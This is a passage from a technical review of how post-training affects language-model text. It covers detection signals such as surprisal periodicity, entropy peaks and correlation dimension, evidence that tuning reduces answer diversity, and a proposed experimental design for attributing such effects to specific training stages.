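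The researchers found periods in the surprisals of 30.06 per cent of news articles continued by Llama 3 70B, compared with 14.80 per cent of those written by humans. Repeated phrases explained little of the gap. After adjusting for them using a sample of 150 articles, the researchers estimated the model's share at 27.86 per cent. The difference was greatest for periods of more than 50 tokens, and the researchers suggest that the model gave successive paragraphs a similar structure.

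By design, the method should find a candidate period in about 10 per cent of documents with no rhythm, and it found one in only 8.84 per cent of the *Wall Street Journal* articles in the study. It therefore does not establish that ordinary newspaper prose has periods, although chance alone would not explain why the rate was twice as high in model text. Post-training probably did not cause the higher rate, because the model-written articles came from data collected by Liu and colleagues, who used base models for news.

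#### Total energy ignores order

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecDetect*, found that human text had much higher total spectral energy than model text, while measures of the spectrum's shape overlapped heavily. They describe the greater energy as a sign of "generative vitality". A standard identity gives it a simpler meaning:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}|F_k|^2=n\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}x_t^2.$$

Here $x_t$ is the surprisal minus its average, not divided by the standard deviation. For texts of equal length, total energy is the variance of the surprisals times a constant, so shuffling them would not change it. Luo and colleagues sum over half of the frequencies, which gives almost exactly half the total. Their result shows that surprisal varies more in human text, but the overlap in shape suggests that the order of the fluctuations contributed little to the separation.

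### Local fluctuations of entropy

Wang and colleagues studied a related series, the entropy of a scoring model's next-token distribution at each position. They measured how far the peaks in this series rise above the valleys around them. For each peak, they found the lowest point on each side before the series reached a higher peak or the end of the text, and subtracted the higher of these two low points from the peak. The relative peak prominence is the sum of these differences divided by the sum of all the entropies.

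For example, in a series of entropies of 0.5, 3, 1, 2 and 0.5 bits, the peak at 3 rises 2.5 bits above its surroundings. The peak at 2 rises only 1 bit, because the dip between it and the higher peak falls only to 1. The two rises add up to 3.5 bits and the entropies to 7, so the relative prominence is 0.5.

Human text had the lowest values. Text from a tuned OLMo model had higher values when the model continued a human opening, and the highest when it followed an instruction. But instructions make model text score more like human text on detectors that compare a text's surprisal with the cross-entropy between two scoring models, because they lower mainly the cross-entropy. One such detector, Binoculars, ranked a random human text and a random model text correctly only 59.9 per cent of the time, where guessing gives 50 per cent. Relative peak prominence ranked them correctly 87.1 per cent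 of the time across five tuned models and seven datasets.

Most of that success comes from mean entropy, which ignores order and gave 81.2 per cent on its own. The height of the peaks, without division by the mean, gave 59.7 per cent. The method did poorly on biomedical answers, at 56.3 per cent, because human technical writing has similar peaks. The test included no base models, so the higher values could come from earlier training as well as from post-training.

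These results are compatible with the finding that human text fluctuates more, because Luo and colleagues measured the absolute size of fluctuations in surprisal, while Wang and colleagues measured fluctuations in entropy relative to its mean. If a model's next-token predictions are certain for most tokens and uncertain for a few, the fluctuations in its text can be small in absolute terms but large relative to a very low average.

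Peak prominence mostly reflects changes over a few tokens, so it is a weak test of long-range organisation. The same is true of the method in *Black-Box Detection of LLM-Generated Text Using Generalized Jensen Shannon Divergence*, which sorts surprisals into a few levels and compares how often human and model texts move between levels from one token to the next.

### Correlation dimension

Surprisal keeps only one probability from each prediction, that of the token that actually came next. Du and Tanaka-Ishii (2025), in *Correlation Dimension of Auto-Regressive Large Language Models*, use the whole prediction. At each position they list the log-probabilities of all possible next tokens and treat the list as a point in a space with one dimension per token. Two points lie close together when the scoring model expects similar continuations. The correlation dimension $d$ describes how the share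 of pairs closer than $\varepsilon$ grows with $\varepsilon$:

$$C(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{d}\qquad\text{for small }\varepsilon.$$

The dimension $d$ is low when the text keeps returning to a few similar situations, because many pairs are then already close at small distances, and high when the text rarely returns to the same situation. Articles from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy had a dimension of about 6.5 with well-trained scoring models. The dimension was below 2 for explicitly repetitive text, near 5 for computer code, and above 10 for randomly shuffled text.

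The count treats all pairs alike, however far apart they are in the text, so long-range structure affects it only through the scoring model's context. The dimension for the encyclopaedia articles rose from about 3 to 8 as the available context grew to 32 tokens, then fell towards 6.5 with longer contexts. Du and Tanaka-Ishii suggest that a model first distinguishes more situations and later learns which distinctions make no difference.

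To test whether the measure detects bad writing, they had GPT-4o answer 20 general questions normally and then produce deliberately poor answers.

| Type of answer | Correlation dimension | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 5.04 | 10.79 |
| Repetitive | 3.80 | 1.25 |
| Incoherent | 3.96 | 13.24 |
| Bland | 4.51 | 4.24 |

All three faults lowered the dimension, while perplexity fell for repetitive and bland answers and rose for incoherent ones. The dimension is therefore a convenient general warning, but it does not identify the fault. The low dimension of the incoherent answers is odd, because shuffled text has a very high one. A tuned model asked to write incoherently may produce a narrow imitation of incoherence, which would differ from the text of a model that becomes incoherent by accident.

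The choice of scoring model can affect the dimension more than it affects the Hurst exponent. On an encyclopaedia article with a long list of obscure scholars, the dimension was 3.14 with one Falcon 3 model and 8.49 with a larger one. The larger model could recall the names, which the smaller one made up. A comparison of base and tuned text could therefore be distorted if one of them mentions more facts that the scoring model can recall.

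In a harder test of generation, models had to continue a list of random names for about 500 tokens. The dimension ranged from 3.54 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 8.89 for Yi1.5-34B, and across eight models it closely followed scores on a test of long text completion, with a rank correlation of 0.95. The tuned models were spread across this range, with GLM4-9B-Chat at 6.45 and LongWriter-GLM4-9B, a related model tuned for long outputs, at 8.01. The test did not compare any tuned model with its own base model, but the gap between these two suggests that the kind of fine-tuning could matter as much as whether a model was fine-tuned at all.

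## Evidence that post-training reduces diversity across samples

Most studies since 2022 that compared many answers from each model found that tuned models' answers are more alike than those of base models. But the studies disagree about which stage of training is responsible, and they use different criteria for whether two answers differ.

### How to compare answers

Researchers compare either many answers to one prompt or single answers to many prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, did both. They drew $K=16$ answers to each of $N=500$ prompts at a temperature of 1. If $O_i$ is the set of answers to prompt $i$, and $D$ is any measure of how much the texts in a set differ, then

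$$D_{\text{per prompt}}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}D(O_i),\qquad D_{\text{across prompts}}=D\bigl(\{\text{first answer in each }O_i\}\bigr).$$

A model that always gives the same answer to a given prompt has no diversity within a prompt, but it may still have plenty across prompts because the prompts differ. If it also gives every answer the same opening and structure, its diversity across prompts falls too.

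The simplest choice of $D$ counts distinct word sequences. To correct for length, Kirk and colleagues divide the count by the number they would expect from random draws. For $C$ sequences in total, of which $U$ are different, and $V$ possible sequences, the score is

$$\frac{U}{V\left[1-(1-1/V)^{C}\right]}.$$

This measure treats a paraphrase as something new. Sixteen retellings of one plot in fresh words would score highly.

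Embedding distance is meant to ignore wording. If $e_i$ is the embedding of answer $i$, the score is one minus the average cosine similarity between pairs:

$$D_{\text{meaning}}=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j).$$

*Benchmarking Linguistic Diversity of Large Language Models* (2024) divides the distance by two, so the same answers would get half the score on its scale.

Average distance is also a poor measure of the number of different ideas. Suppose all pairs of different ideas are equally far apart. If one idea makes up 80 per cent of the answers and 20 others make up 1 per cent each, two random answers differ 36 per cent of the time. With only two ideas, split 77 to 23, the figure is almost the same, at 35 per cent. The Vendi score addresses this by converting the similarities between answers into an effective number of different answers, from 1 when all are identical to $K$ when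 all are completely dissimilar.

Counting distinct answers requires a rule for when two answers are the same. In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) treat two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing the other. A story with new character names but the same plot does not count as new. They trained a classifier on 1,000 pairs they labelled by hand, and it agreed with human labels on 79 per cent of 100 test pairs. To group answers, the classifier compares each new answer with one member of every existing group, so errors add up. If it wrongly matched two different answers 20 per cent of the time, ten answers that were all different would count as only about 5.5 on average.

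Compression can reveal exact repeats. One way is to compress all the answers together, then divide the compressed size by the total size of the answers compressed separately. For 16 identical answers, the ratio is close to 1/16 if the compressor can search back far enough. Like a count of word sequences, this method treats a paraphrase as new.

### The first reports

The discussion of "mode collapse" in language models began with informal experiments. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a blog post by a researcher known as janus at the AI safety company Conjecture, compared OpenAI's early model davinci with a tuned model, text-davinci-002. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the tuned model concentrated its probability on 97. The tuned model also answered the question "are bugs real?" in nearly the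 same way every time, saying that there is no one answer.

Two further tests suggested that a lower temperature did not fully explain this. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text soon became nonsense. When janus changed words partway through a reply, the model usually still ended with almost the same sentence, which *Mysteries of mode collapse* calls an attractor.

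The post originally blamed RLHF, but janus later learned that OpenAI had not used RLHF to train text-davinci-002. A reply from Conjecture, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, describes text-davinci-002 as fine-tuned on highly rated samples. It reports that text-davinci-003, which was trained with RLHF, showed no preference for 97. Across four requests for random numbers, the base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the tuned models.

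This was good evidence that a model can collapse without RLHF, but weak evidence that RLHF is harmless. The main tests covered only a few prompts, all with single numbers as answers. The reply also argued that the KL penalty keeps a model's entropy close to that of its base model, but the penalty gives little protection for long texts, as the two-mode example showed.

A commenter objected that text-davinci-003 wrote far more uniform poetry than text-davinci-002, and that entropy per token might not reveal it. The example was Paul Christiano's anecdote about a model that OpenAI had accidentally over-optimised for positive sentiment, whose text ended up describing a wedding party whatever the prompt. If a base model chooses evenly among 1,024 kinds of ending and its tuned version always chooses a wedding, tuning removes 10 bits of entropy. That is 0.5% of the total in a 1,000-token story with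 2 bits of entropy per token.

Kirk and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison in 2023. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with supervised fine-tuning and then with RLHF with a KL penalty. They also tested existing instruction-following models trained similarly. RLHF substantially reduced diversity among responses to the same prompt compared with supervised fine-tuning alone. Diversity across prompts fell less, and only on some measures.

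The comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, but it does not measure how much variety supervised fine-tuning had already removed. Supervised fine-tuning of the instruction-following models used examples from text-davinci-003, so these models had learned from the output of an RLHF-tuned model before their own RLHF began.

### Losses at each stage

Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity at each stage of Olmo 3's post-training. They tested 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, from summarising news to answering contested questions, and drew 16 answers per prompt. Besides the Think version, they tested an Instruct version, which answers without reasoning first, and six "RL-Zero" versions, which went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The table gives changes in average embedding distance as a percentage of the base model's value.

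| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7 | 93 |

Think's fine-tuning data came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the breadth of the data affects when diversity disappears. This is plausible, but Instruct's fine-tuning started from the Think model that had already lost 62 per cent of its diversity, so Instruct's figure of −38 is the net result of two rounds of training, the second of which restored some of the diversity lost in the first. DPO also had less diversity left to remove in Think than in Instruct.

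Reinforcement learning alone appeared to reduce diversity very little in the RL-Zero versions, but this may be because the training changed them too little. They answered between 50 and 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with 56 per cent for the base model and 93 per cent for Think.

When the researchers made the Think models answer immediately, without reasoning first, accuracy fell on hard tasks, but variety, measured by embedding distance, barely changed. It rose slightly for stories, by 0.046. The loss of variety therefore comes mostly from what the models have learned rather than from writing out their reasoning before they answer.

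The effective number of different answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 on average, and from 6.9 to about 2.6 for stories. All of these figures come from sampling at a temperature of 0.6, whereas the base model's developers recommend 1.0. The base model's answers would probably have been more varied at 1.0, which would have made the measured loss of diversity larger.

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) chose tasks where the right distribution is known. They asked Llama 3.1 and four tuned versions of it for a random integer from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and their answers were roughly ten or more times as far from an even spread as the base models' answers. The base models' most common answer was also 7, so tuning seems to have exaggerated an existing preference.

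When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the tuned models used the 11 possible numbers more evenly, and three of the four larger ones came closer to an even spread than the base model. But they did this by avoiding repeats. Truly random sequences of this kind most often have three repeats, as did the base models' sequences, while the tuned models' sequences most often had none. Ten different numbers in random order have an entropy of 25.3 bits, compared with 34.6 for ten independent draws. This loss would be visible in the entropy of whole sequences but not in a count of how often each number occurs.

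West and Potts also had the models play games against an opponent that knew their probabilities and picked the best response to their most likely move. In hide and seek, the model chose one of seven hiding places in each round. The table gives the percentage of rounds won minus the percentage lost.

| Training so far | Rock paper scissors, 8B | Rock paper scissors, 70B | Hide and seek, 8B | Hide and seek, 70B |
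|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | −21.6 | −15.0 | 33.8 | 51.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | −25.4 | −21.3 | −18.2 | 6.2 |
| Then DPO | −34.9 | −34.0 | −50.0 | −30.2 |
| Then reinforcement learning | −40.1 | −33.6 | −55.2 | −33.6 |
| Perfectly random player | 0 | 0 | 71.4 | 71.4 |

Supervised fine-tuning did the most damage in hide and seek, and DPO did the most in rock paper scissors. Reinforcement learning did little further damage in most cases. The most damaging stage therefore depends on the task, even with the same models and training data. In a small contest judged by people, the base models also wrote the most original poems.

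Other work suggests that reinforcement learning can make a model's answers noticeably less varied. *Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) found that RLHF usually reduced the diversity of Llama and Qwen models. In *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen model with rewards for correct mathematics answers and sampled 256 answers per question before and after training. Accuracy on the test questions rose from 62.6 to 74.8 per cent, while the entropy of the answers fell.

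Kim and colleagues also argue that training makes the model better at easier questions but worse at the hardest ones. The trained model never solved 16.7 per cent of the questions that the base model had solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, but chance would produce a similar figure. A model with a 2 in 256 chance of solving a question has a 13 per cent chance of failing 256 times in a row. It is more informative that the trained model did not improve on most of these questions but improved greatly on easier ones.

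The evidence that post-training reduces diversity is stronger for supervised fine-tuning on narrow data and for preference tuning, such as DPO or RLHF, than for reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A training stage can only remove diversity that earlier stages left, so a method that reduces diversity in one model can appear harmless in another.

### Sameness between models, and comparisons with people

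Different models may also give the same answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests from real users to more than 70 models and drew 50 answers to each request from each model. They report detailed results for 25 of the models. In 79 per cent of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to a request exceeded 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto for a social media page, word for word: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

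These similarities are hard to interpret without knowing how similar answers with different ideas usually are. Answers to unrelated requests score only about 0.1, but they share no topic or format. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) provides a better baseline, using answers from 43 of the original models. It compares pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Their typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of the range between models is about what different ideas would produce.

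Some of the effect remains among pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues found that between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs exceeded a similarity of 0.8, compared with 61.2 per cent of all pairs in one of the original experiments by Jiang and colleagues. Schaeffer and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold difference. That comparison may be misleading, because Jiang and colleagues call their figure a share of pairs, but a matching chart in their paper counts the average similarity for each request, and a share of averages is not directly comparable with a share of single pairs.

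The two groups also disagree about the best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time. *Artificial Hivemind* originally described two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 of these metaphors and found that 90.2 per cent mentioned a river, only 3.3 per cent mentioned weaving, and the rest made many different rare comparisons. This contradicts the two-cluster description, but it is still striking that about nine in ten answers shared one idea. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* still describes two clusters, but calls them visual clusters in a two-dimensional plot.

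Neither paper compares the models' answers with people's, and people have also likened time to a river since antiquity. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers to three prompts but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions. The papers also don't isolate the effect of post-training. Models could agree because they learned from similar web pages, because their developers tuned them in similar ways, or because some were trained on other models' output.

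Zhang and colleagues included a human comparison, in which eight of the researchers answered 100 prompts such as "Tell me a riddle". Their answers were more varied than those of most of the 20 tuned models tested. Since all eight worked or studied at one institution, a broader group's answers would probably have varied even more. The table shows how many distinct answers some of the models gave in ten attempts at a temperature of 1, over all 1,100 prompts in the benchmark. The utility score, out of 10, also accounts for quality.

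| Model | Distinct answers in 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |

The smallest Llama model gave more than twice as many distinct answers as the largest but had lower utility, so some of its distinct answers were probably poor. In the Gemma family, the small model did better on both measures. These tuned models were less varied than people, but the benchmark did not include base models, so it does not show that post-training caused the difference.

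Changing the prompt can restore some variety. Zhang and colleagues obtained more distinct answers by asking a model for another answer while keeping its earlier ones in the conversation. Schaeffer and colleagues told 15 models to act as a poet known for startling imagery. The share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent, though the effective number of ideas did not rise significantly. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that inference-time changes alone cannot fix the loss, but their test only removed the reasoning step, so it is too narrow to establish that.

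### Diversity among answers that are good enough

A base model can get a high diversity score by writing many kinds of nonsense. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore measure "effective semantic diversity", which counts variety only among acceptable answers. They wrote 108 open-ended coding tasks that specify a program's input but not what the program should do. A program is valid if it runs without errors on every test input, and two valid programs count as the same if they give the same output as each other on every test input. One version of the score is the number of different valid programs divided by the number of attempts.

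Suppose one model makes 32 attempts and writes 8 valid programs, all different. Another also makes 32 attempts and writes 24 valid programs that do 12 different things. The first scores 0.25 (8/32) and the second 0.375 (12/32), although half of the second model's valid programs are duplicates.

Shypula and colleagues found roughly this when they compared models at different stages of tuning. The table shows the change from supervised fine-tuning to versions that also went through reinforcement learning, measured in Cohen's $d$, the difference divided by the standard deviation. Values above 0.8 count as large. The researchers also tested 100 story prompts, using a language model to judge quality and overlap in themes.

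| What the measure compares | Code | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Validity or quality | +3.19 | +5.79 |
| Effective semantic diversity | +2.49 | +2.76 |
| Behaviour of valid programs only | −3.12 | not measured |
| Meaning, ignoring quality | −2.29 | −4.67 |
| Distinct word sequences | −1.20 | +3.60 |
| Program structure | −2.43 | not measured |

Effective diversity rose because the models produced more acceptable answers. Among valid programs alone, reinforcement learning increased duplication. The study therefore qualifies the case against preference tuning without overturning it. The tuned model may well give more variety to someone who needs working programs, but the negative figure for valid programs is the better measure of whether good answers have become more alike.

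The story results agree with those of Karouzos and colleagues, who also found that wording became more varied while meaning became less varied. The effective score for stories multiplies the quality of both answers by their difference in meaning, so a large gain in quality can hide a large loss of thematic variety. For example, if each answer's quality rises from 0.4 to 0.9 and their difference falls from 0.8 to 0.3, the score still rises from 0.13 to 0.24.

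The pairwise version of the score for code has another weakness, which is that the paper's definition counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that writes the same working program in half of its 32 attempts and fails in the rest would score 0.52, while a model that writes that program correctly every time would score zero. If the experiments followed this definition, invalid programs inflate the diversity scores of models that often fail.

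Some evidence suggests that post-training is not the source of stylistic distortion. A 2026 analysis of 17 models tracked 24 linguistic features, including punctuation, and found no significant difference between matched base and tuned models in how their use of these features diverged (reported $p$-values were above 0.25). With so few pairs of models, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. It also measured only how often models use certain features, so a model could use semicolons at the same rate as before while telling far fewer different stories.

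### Which losses an entropy rate would reveal

An entropy rate is most sensitive to a loss of diversity when the affected choice makes up most of the answer. A uniform choice among 11 numbers has 3.46 bits of entropy, and a model that outputs 7 most of the time has much less. The model's probabilities for a single token are enough to detect this loss.

The loss of themes in stories is much smaller in bits. In Karouzos and colleagues' data, the effective number of kinds of story fell from 6.9 to 2.6. If these numbers represent equally likely themes, the loss is about 1.4 bits per story, or 0.14 per cent of the entropy of a 500-token story at 2 bits per token. The true loss may be larger, because sixteen answers can show at most 16 kinds of story, but even 10 bits would be only 1 per cent.

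Entropy per token falls sharply when tuned models write stories, as the branching-factor results showed, so a researcher would notice the change. Much of that fall could come from more predictable wording, whether or not the stories also became less varied in theme. Cheng and colleagues found that answers with higher entropy per token tend to differ more in meaning, but a researcher can't tell from this general tendency which kind of variety a particular model has lost.

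The two can also move in opposite directions. *When RL Fails after SFT* (2026) compared three versions of a model, each with more supervised fine-tuning on mathematics than the last. The last column shows how many percentage points accuracy rose when the model could make several attempts and needed only one to be correct.

| Fine-tuning | Entropy per token | Accuracy, one attempt | Gain from several attempts |
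|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 0.281 | 9.7 | 13.7 |
| Moderate | 0.184 | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Heavy | 0.024 | 15.8 | 11.2 |

Entropy fell by about a third from light to moderate fine-tuning, but the gain from repeated attempts grew. Both fell from moderate to heavy fine-tuning. The gain depends on accuracy as well as variety, so it does not measure diversity alone. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* also separates the diversity of token predictions from that of finished outputs, and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

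Sameness across prompts is even harder to detect with entropy. If a model writes about a wedding whatever the prompt, but a different wedding each time, its entropy for any single prompt can stay high. Comparing answers to different prompts would reveal the problem.

A single model's entropy rate cannot show that it gives the same answers as its competitors, and pooling the models' answers barely helps. Suppose 25 models have the same entropy. If they also share one distribution over answers, the pool has that entropy too. If no two models ever give the same answer, the pool has only $\log_2 25$, or 4.6, more bits per answer, which is negligible in a long text.

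## Designing a test that attributes a distortion to post-training

A test can attribute a difference between texts to post-training only if it changes the training and holds everything else constant. Many of the studies above lacked a base model, or gave the base and tuned models different prompts, lengths or sampling settings. The procedure below combines the best parts of several designs, and a small research group could run it on open models.

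### Choosing the models

The test needs a model family with a published checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes one such release, which also includes the training data. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists exact checkpoint names for several OLMo and Tülu models, and *Represented but misread* (2026) adds Apertus 1.5. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a release that also includes checkpoints from separate phases of pre-training, which could show whether some narrowing happens before post-training begins.

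| Family | Published stages after the base model |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters) | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B, Think and Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |
| OLMo 3 7B, RL-Zero | Reinforcement learning only |
| Tülu 3 8B (built on Llama 3.1) | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, final model |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO, final alignment |
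| Instella-MoE | Supervised fine-tuning, DPO, reinforcement learning |

OLMo 2 7B is a good first choice because each post-training stage starts from the model produced by the previous one. In OLMo 3, fine-tuning for the Instruct version started from the Think version, so comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model would not isolate the effect of that stage. Apertus went through reinforcement learning before DPO, so testing it too would help separate the effect of a method from the effect of when it is applied.

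Developers sometimes tune a different model from the published base model. *Coopshift* (2026), which compares 21 checkpoints from seven families, notes that the fine-tuned SmolLM2 model's listed parent is a version with a longer context window. Any difference between the fine-tuned model and the published base model could therefore come partly from the context extension.

### Prompts and formats

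Two kinds of prompt are useful. Openings cut from human documents show how a model's text drifts as it continues them. Requests, such as one for a story on a given subject, leave the kind of text open. Each prompt should come with human text of the same genre and length, preferably by many authors and published after the models were trained. The human text shows whether tuning moved the model's output towards human writing or away from it.

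The prompts should not appear in the post-training data, since a model might give nearly identical answers to a question it was trained on. Karouzos and colleagues searched Olmo 3's post-training data for 13-word sequences from their test questions. Overlap was at most 2 per cent for nine of their 15 tasks, including story writing, but between 7 and 30 per cent for the other six.

No single format suits both base and tuned models. When Cheng and colleagues asked for a solution to an overworked student's problems, one base model added another question about what she should do. Base models also often returned nothing for some coding prompts that ended with the marker that closes a code block, until the researchers removed it. Tuned models given an unfinished sentence in the chat format often commented on the scene or asked what the user wanted instead of continuing it.

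Sampling under several conditions makes it possible to measure these effects of format:

| Source | Input | Temperature | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Plain text | 1 | Reference |
| Base model | Plain text | 0.8 | A known sharpening |
| Base model | Example answers, then the prompt | 1 | The effect of format without training |
| Each tuned stage | Plain text | 1 | The effect of training on identical input |
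| Each tuned stage | Chat format | 1 | Behaviour in normal use |
| People | The same openings or requests | – | Human baseline |

The example answers show the base model what kind of reply to write. They should differ between prompts but stay the same for all samples from one prompt, so that any variety among those samples comes from the model. The researcher also has to cut the output where the base model starts a new question, because otherwise the extra questions count towards its entropy. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, the total entropy of Qwen3's base model on mathematics rose from 56 to 380 nats with five worked examples.

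### An existing study that comes close

*I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) followed much of this design with OLMo 2 7B. It sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts from the base model and its three tuned stages, at temperature 1 without truncation. Another base model, Qwen2.5-3B, then scored the text.

Their measure is based on how well the scoring model predicts an answer after reading the other nine. If $a_n$ is the surprisal of the last answer in bits per byte, averaged over random orders, and $h$ is the average surprisal of the answers read separately, the diversity score is

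$$D=2^{-h}a_n.$$

The first factor keeps random noise from counting as diversity. For example, if answers have a surprisal of 1 bit per byte when read separately and 0.6 bits per byte when read after the others, the score is $0.5\times0.6=0.3$.

On the larger set of prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the base model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. The paper lists a corrected $p$-value of 1.0 for the drop after DPO. This is probably a mistake, because the paper describes the drop as significant and the average difference was 0.675 standard deviations across 150 prompts.

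Supervised fine-tuning appears to cause most of the loss, but the format also changed at that step, from the base model's plain prompts to the chat format. If the base model had scored 0.40 with example answers, about half of the first drop would have come from the format. The later drops are easier to interpret because all the tuned models used the chat format.

### Sampling and equal windows

Sampling at temperature 1 without truncation gives the model's own distribution. Truncation can hide variety even in tuned models. Cheng and colleagues measured a branching factor of 3.07 for the tuned version of Llama 3.1 on stories when they kept 100 candidate tokens at each step, but 6.04 when they kept 5,000.

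Because length affects most of these measures, every comparison should use windows of equal length, measured in characters or bytes if the models have different tokenizers. Khoriaty and colleagues cut all answers to a prompt to the length of the shortest, then dropped the 111 of 300 prompts whose truncated answers were shorter than 50 bytes. Using the same window length for every prompt is simpler, but the researcher should report how many outputs from each model were too short to fill the window. Preventing the model from stopping would fill every window but change the distribution under test.

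The window of text analyzed has to suit the measure. Khoriaty and colleagues allowed at most 100 tokens per answer, which is enough to compare ideas but far too short to study long-range dependence. For reasoning models, the window should contain only the final answer, as in Karouzos and colleagues' study.

A reasonable plan is 200 prompts with 16 samples each, or 3,200 texts per condition. This requires modest compute for models of this size. Cheng and colleagues' main experiment used 240,000 outputs, and they estimated 30 to 40 hours of GPU time for the whole project.

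### The temperature control

Sampling the base model at a temperature of 0.8 sharpens its next-token probabilities by a known amount, and every measure of predictability or variety should change as a result. If a measure does not change, then a null result from it is only weak evidence that post-training had no effect.

Many diversity measures respond to temperature. On a benchmark of answers sampled at different temperatures, Khoriaty and colleagues found rank correlations with temperature of 0.93 for $a_n$, 0.92 for the share of distinct word sequences and 0.75 for a measure based on embeddings.

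The control also shows how much embedding distance falls when a lower temperature reduces entropy by a given amount. Suppose the lower temperature reduces entropy by 10 per cent and embedding distance by 5 per cent, while DPO reduces entropy by the same 10 per cent but embedding distance by 40 per cent. Uniform sharpening would not explain DPO's larger reduction in embedding distance.

In a similar check, Karouzos and colleagues lowered the base model's temperature from 1.0 to 0.6 and raised its top-p setting from 0.7 to 0.95. Embedding distance fell by 11 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in the Think version's supervised fine-tuning. On one set of news summaries, diversity rose by 10 per cent. The higher top-p lets in more unlikely tokens, which partly offsets the lower temperature, so the check probably understates the effect of temperature.

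A temperature of 0.8 could also cause the model to fall into loops. Mikhaylovskiy found that two small models stopped looping at about this temperature, though an earlier study of GPT-2 that he cites put the transition at 0.1. Researchers should count loops in the control samples and add a run at 0.9, which should have a smaller effect in the same direction.

### Error bars

Several answers to one prompt share a subject, so they are not independent observations. If $P$ is the number of prompts and $M$ the number of samples from each, the variance of an average over all the texts is

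$$\frac{A}{P}+\frac{B}{PM},$$

where $A$ is the variance between prompts and $B$ the average variance within a prompt. Taking more samples from each prompt reduces only the second term.

Cheng and colleagues therefore resample whole prompts. They draw 100 prompts with replacement from their set of 100, keep all the answers to each, and recompute the result. The spread over 2,000 repetitions gives the error bar. To compare two models, researchers should draw the same prompts for both in each repetition and record the difference between their results.

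This method can fail for measures computed over all the answers joined together. Drawing a prompt twice duplicates its answers, and the copies would make the text more compressible. Leaving out a different group of prompts each time is safer for measures of compression, repeated passages and vocabulary.

Researchers should also choose the main comparisons in advance and correct for their number, as Khoriaty and colleagues did. Otherwise, a test with ten measures will often show at least one difference by chance.

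### How many texts the test needs

Suppose the Hurst exponents of single texts have a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.09$, and the aim is to detect a difference of $\delta=0.05$ between two models. A common standard is 80 per cent power at the 5 per cent level, meaning that the test detects a real difference of this size four times in five and reports a false one at most one time in twenty. The number of independent texts needed from each model is about

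$$n=\frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{2\times7.85\times0.0081}{0.0025}\approx51.$$

The standard deviation of 0.09 is an assumption, and an estimate from a pilot run should replace it. Exponents measured on single short texts are noisy, so the true value could be higher. If it were 0.18, the test would need 204 texts per model instead of 51. Smaller differences also require many more texts. Alabdulmohsin and Steiner found a 2 per cent gap between tuned models and human news, which is about 0.013, and detecting it would require about 750 texts per group even with a standard deviation of 0.09. Correcting for ten measures would raise the original requirement of 51 texts to 87.

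These numbers assume one text per prompt. If two texts from the same prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, then $m$ texts from each of $P$ prompts are worth only

$$\frac{Pm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent texts. With $\rho=0.2$, 100 texts from 10 prompts are worth about 36. Even an unlimited number of samples from those 10 prompts would be worth only 50, which is one short of the target.

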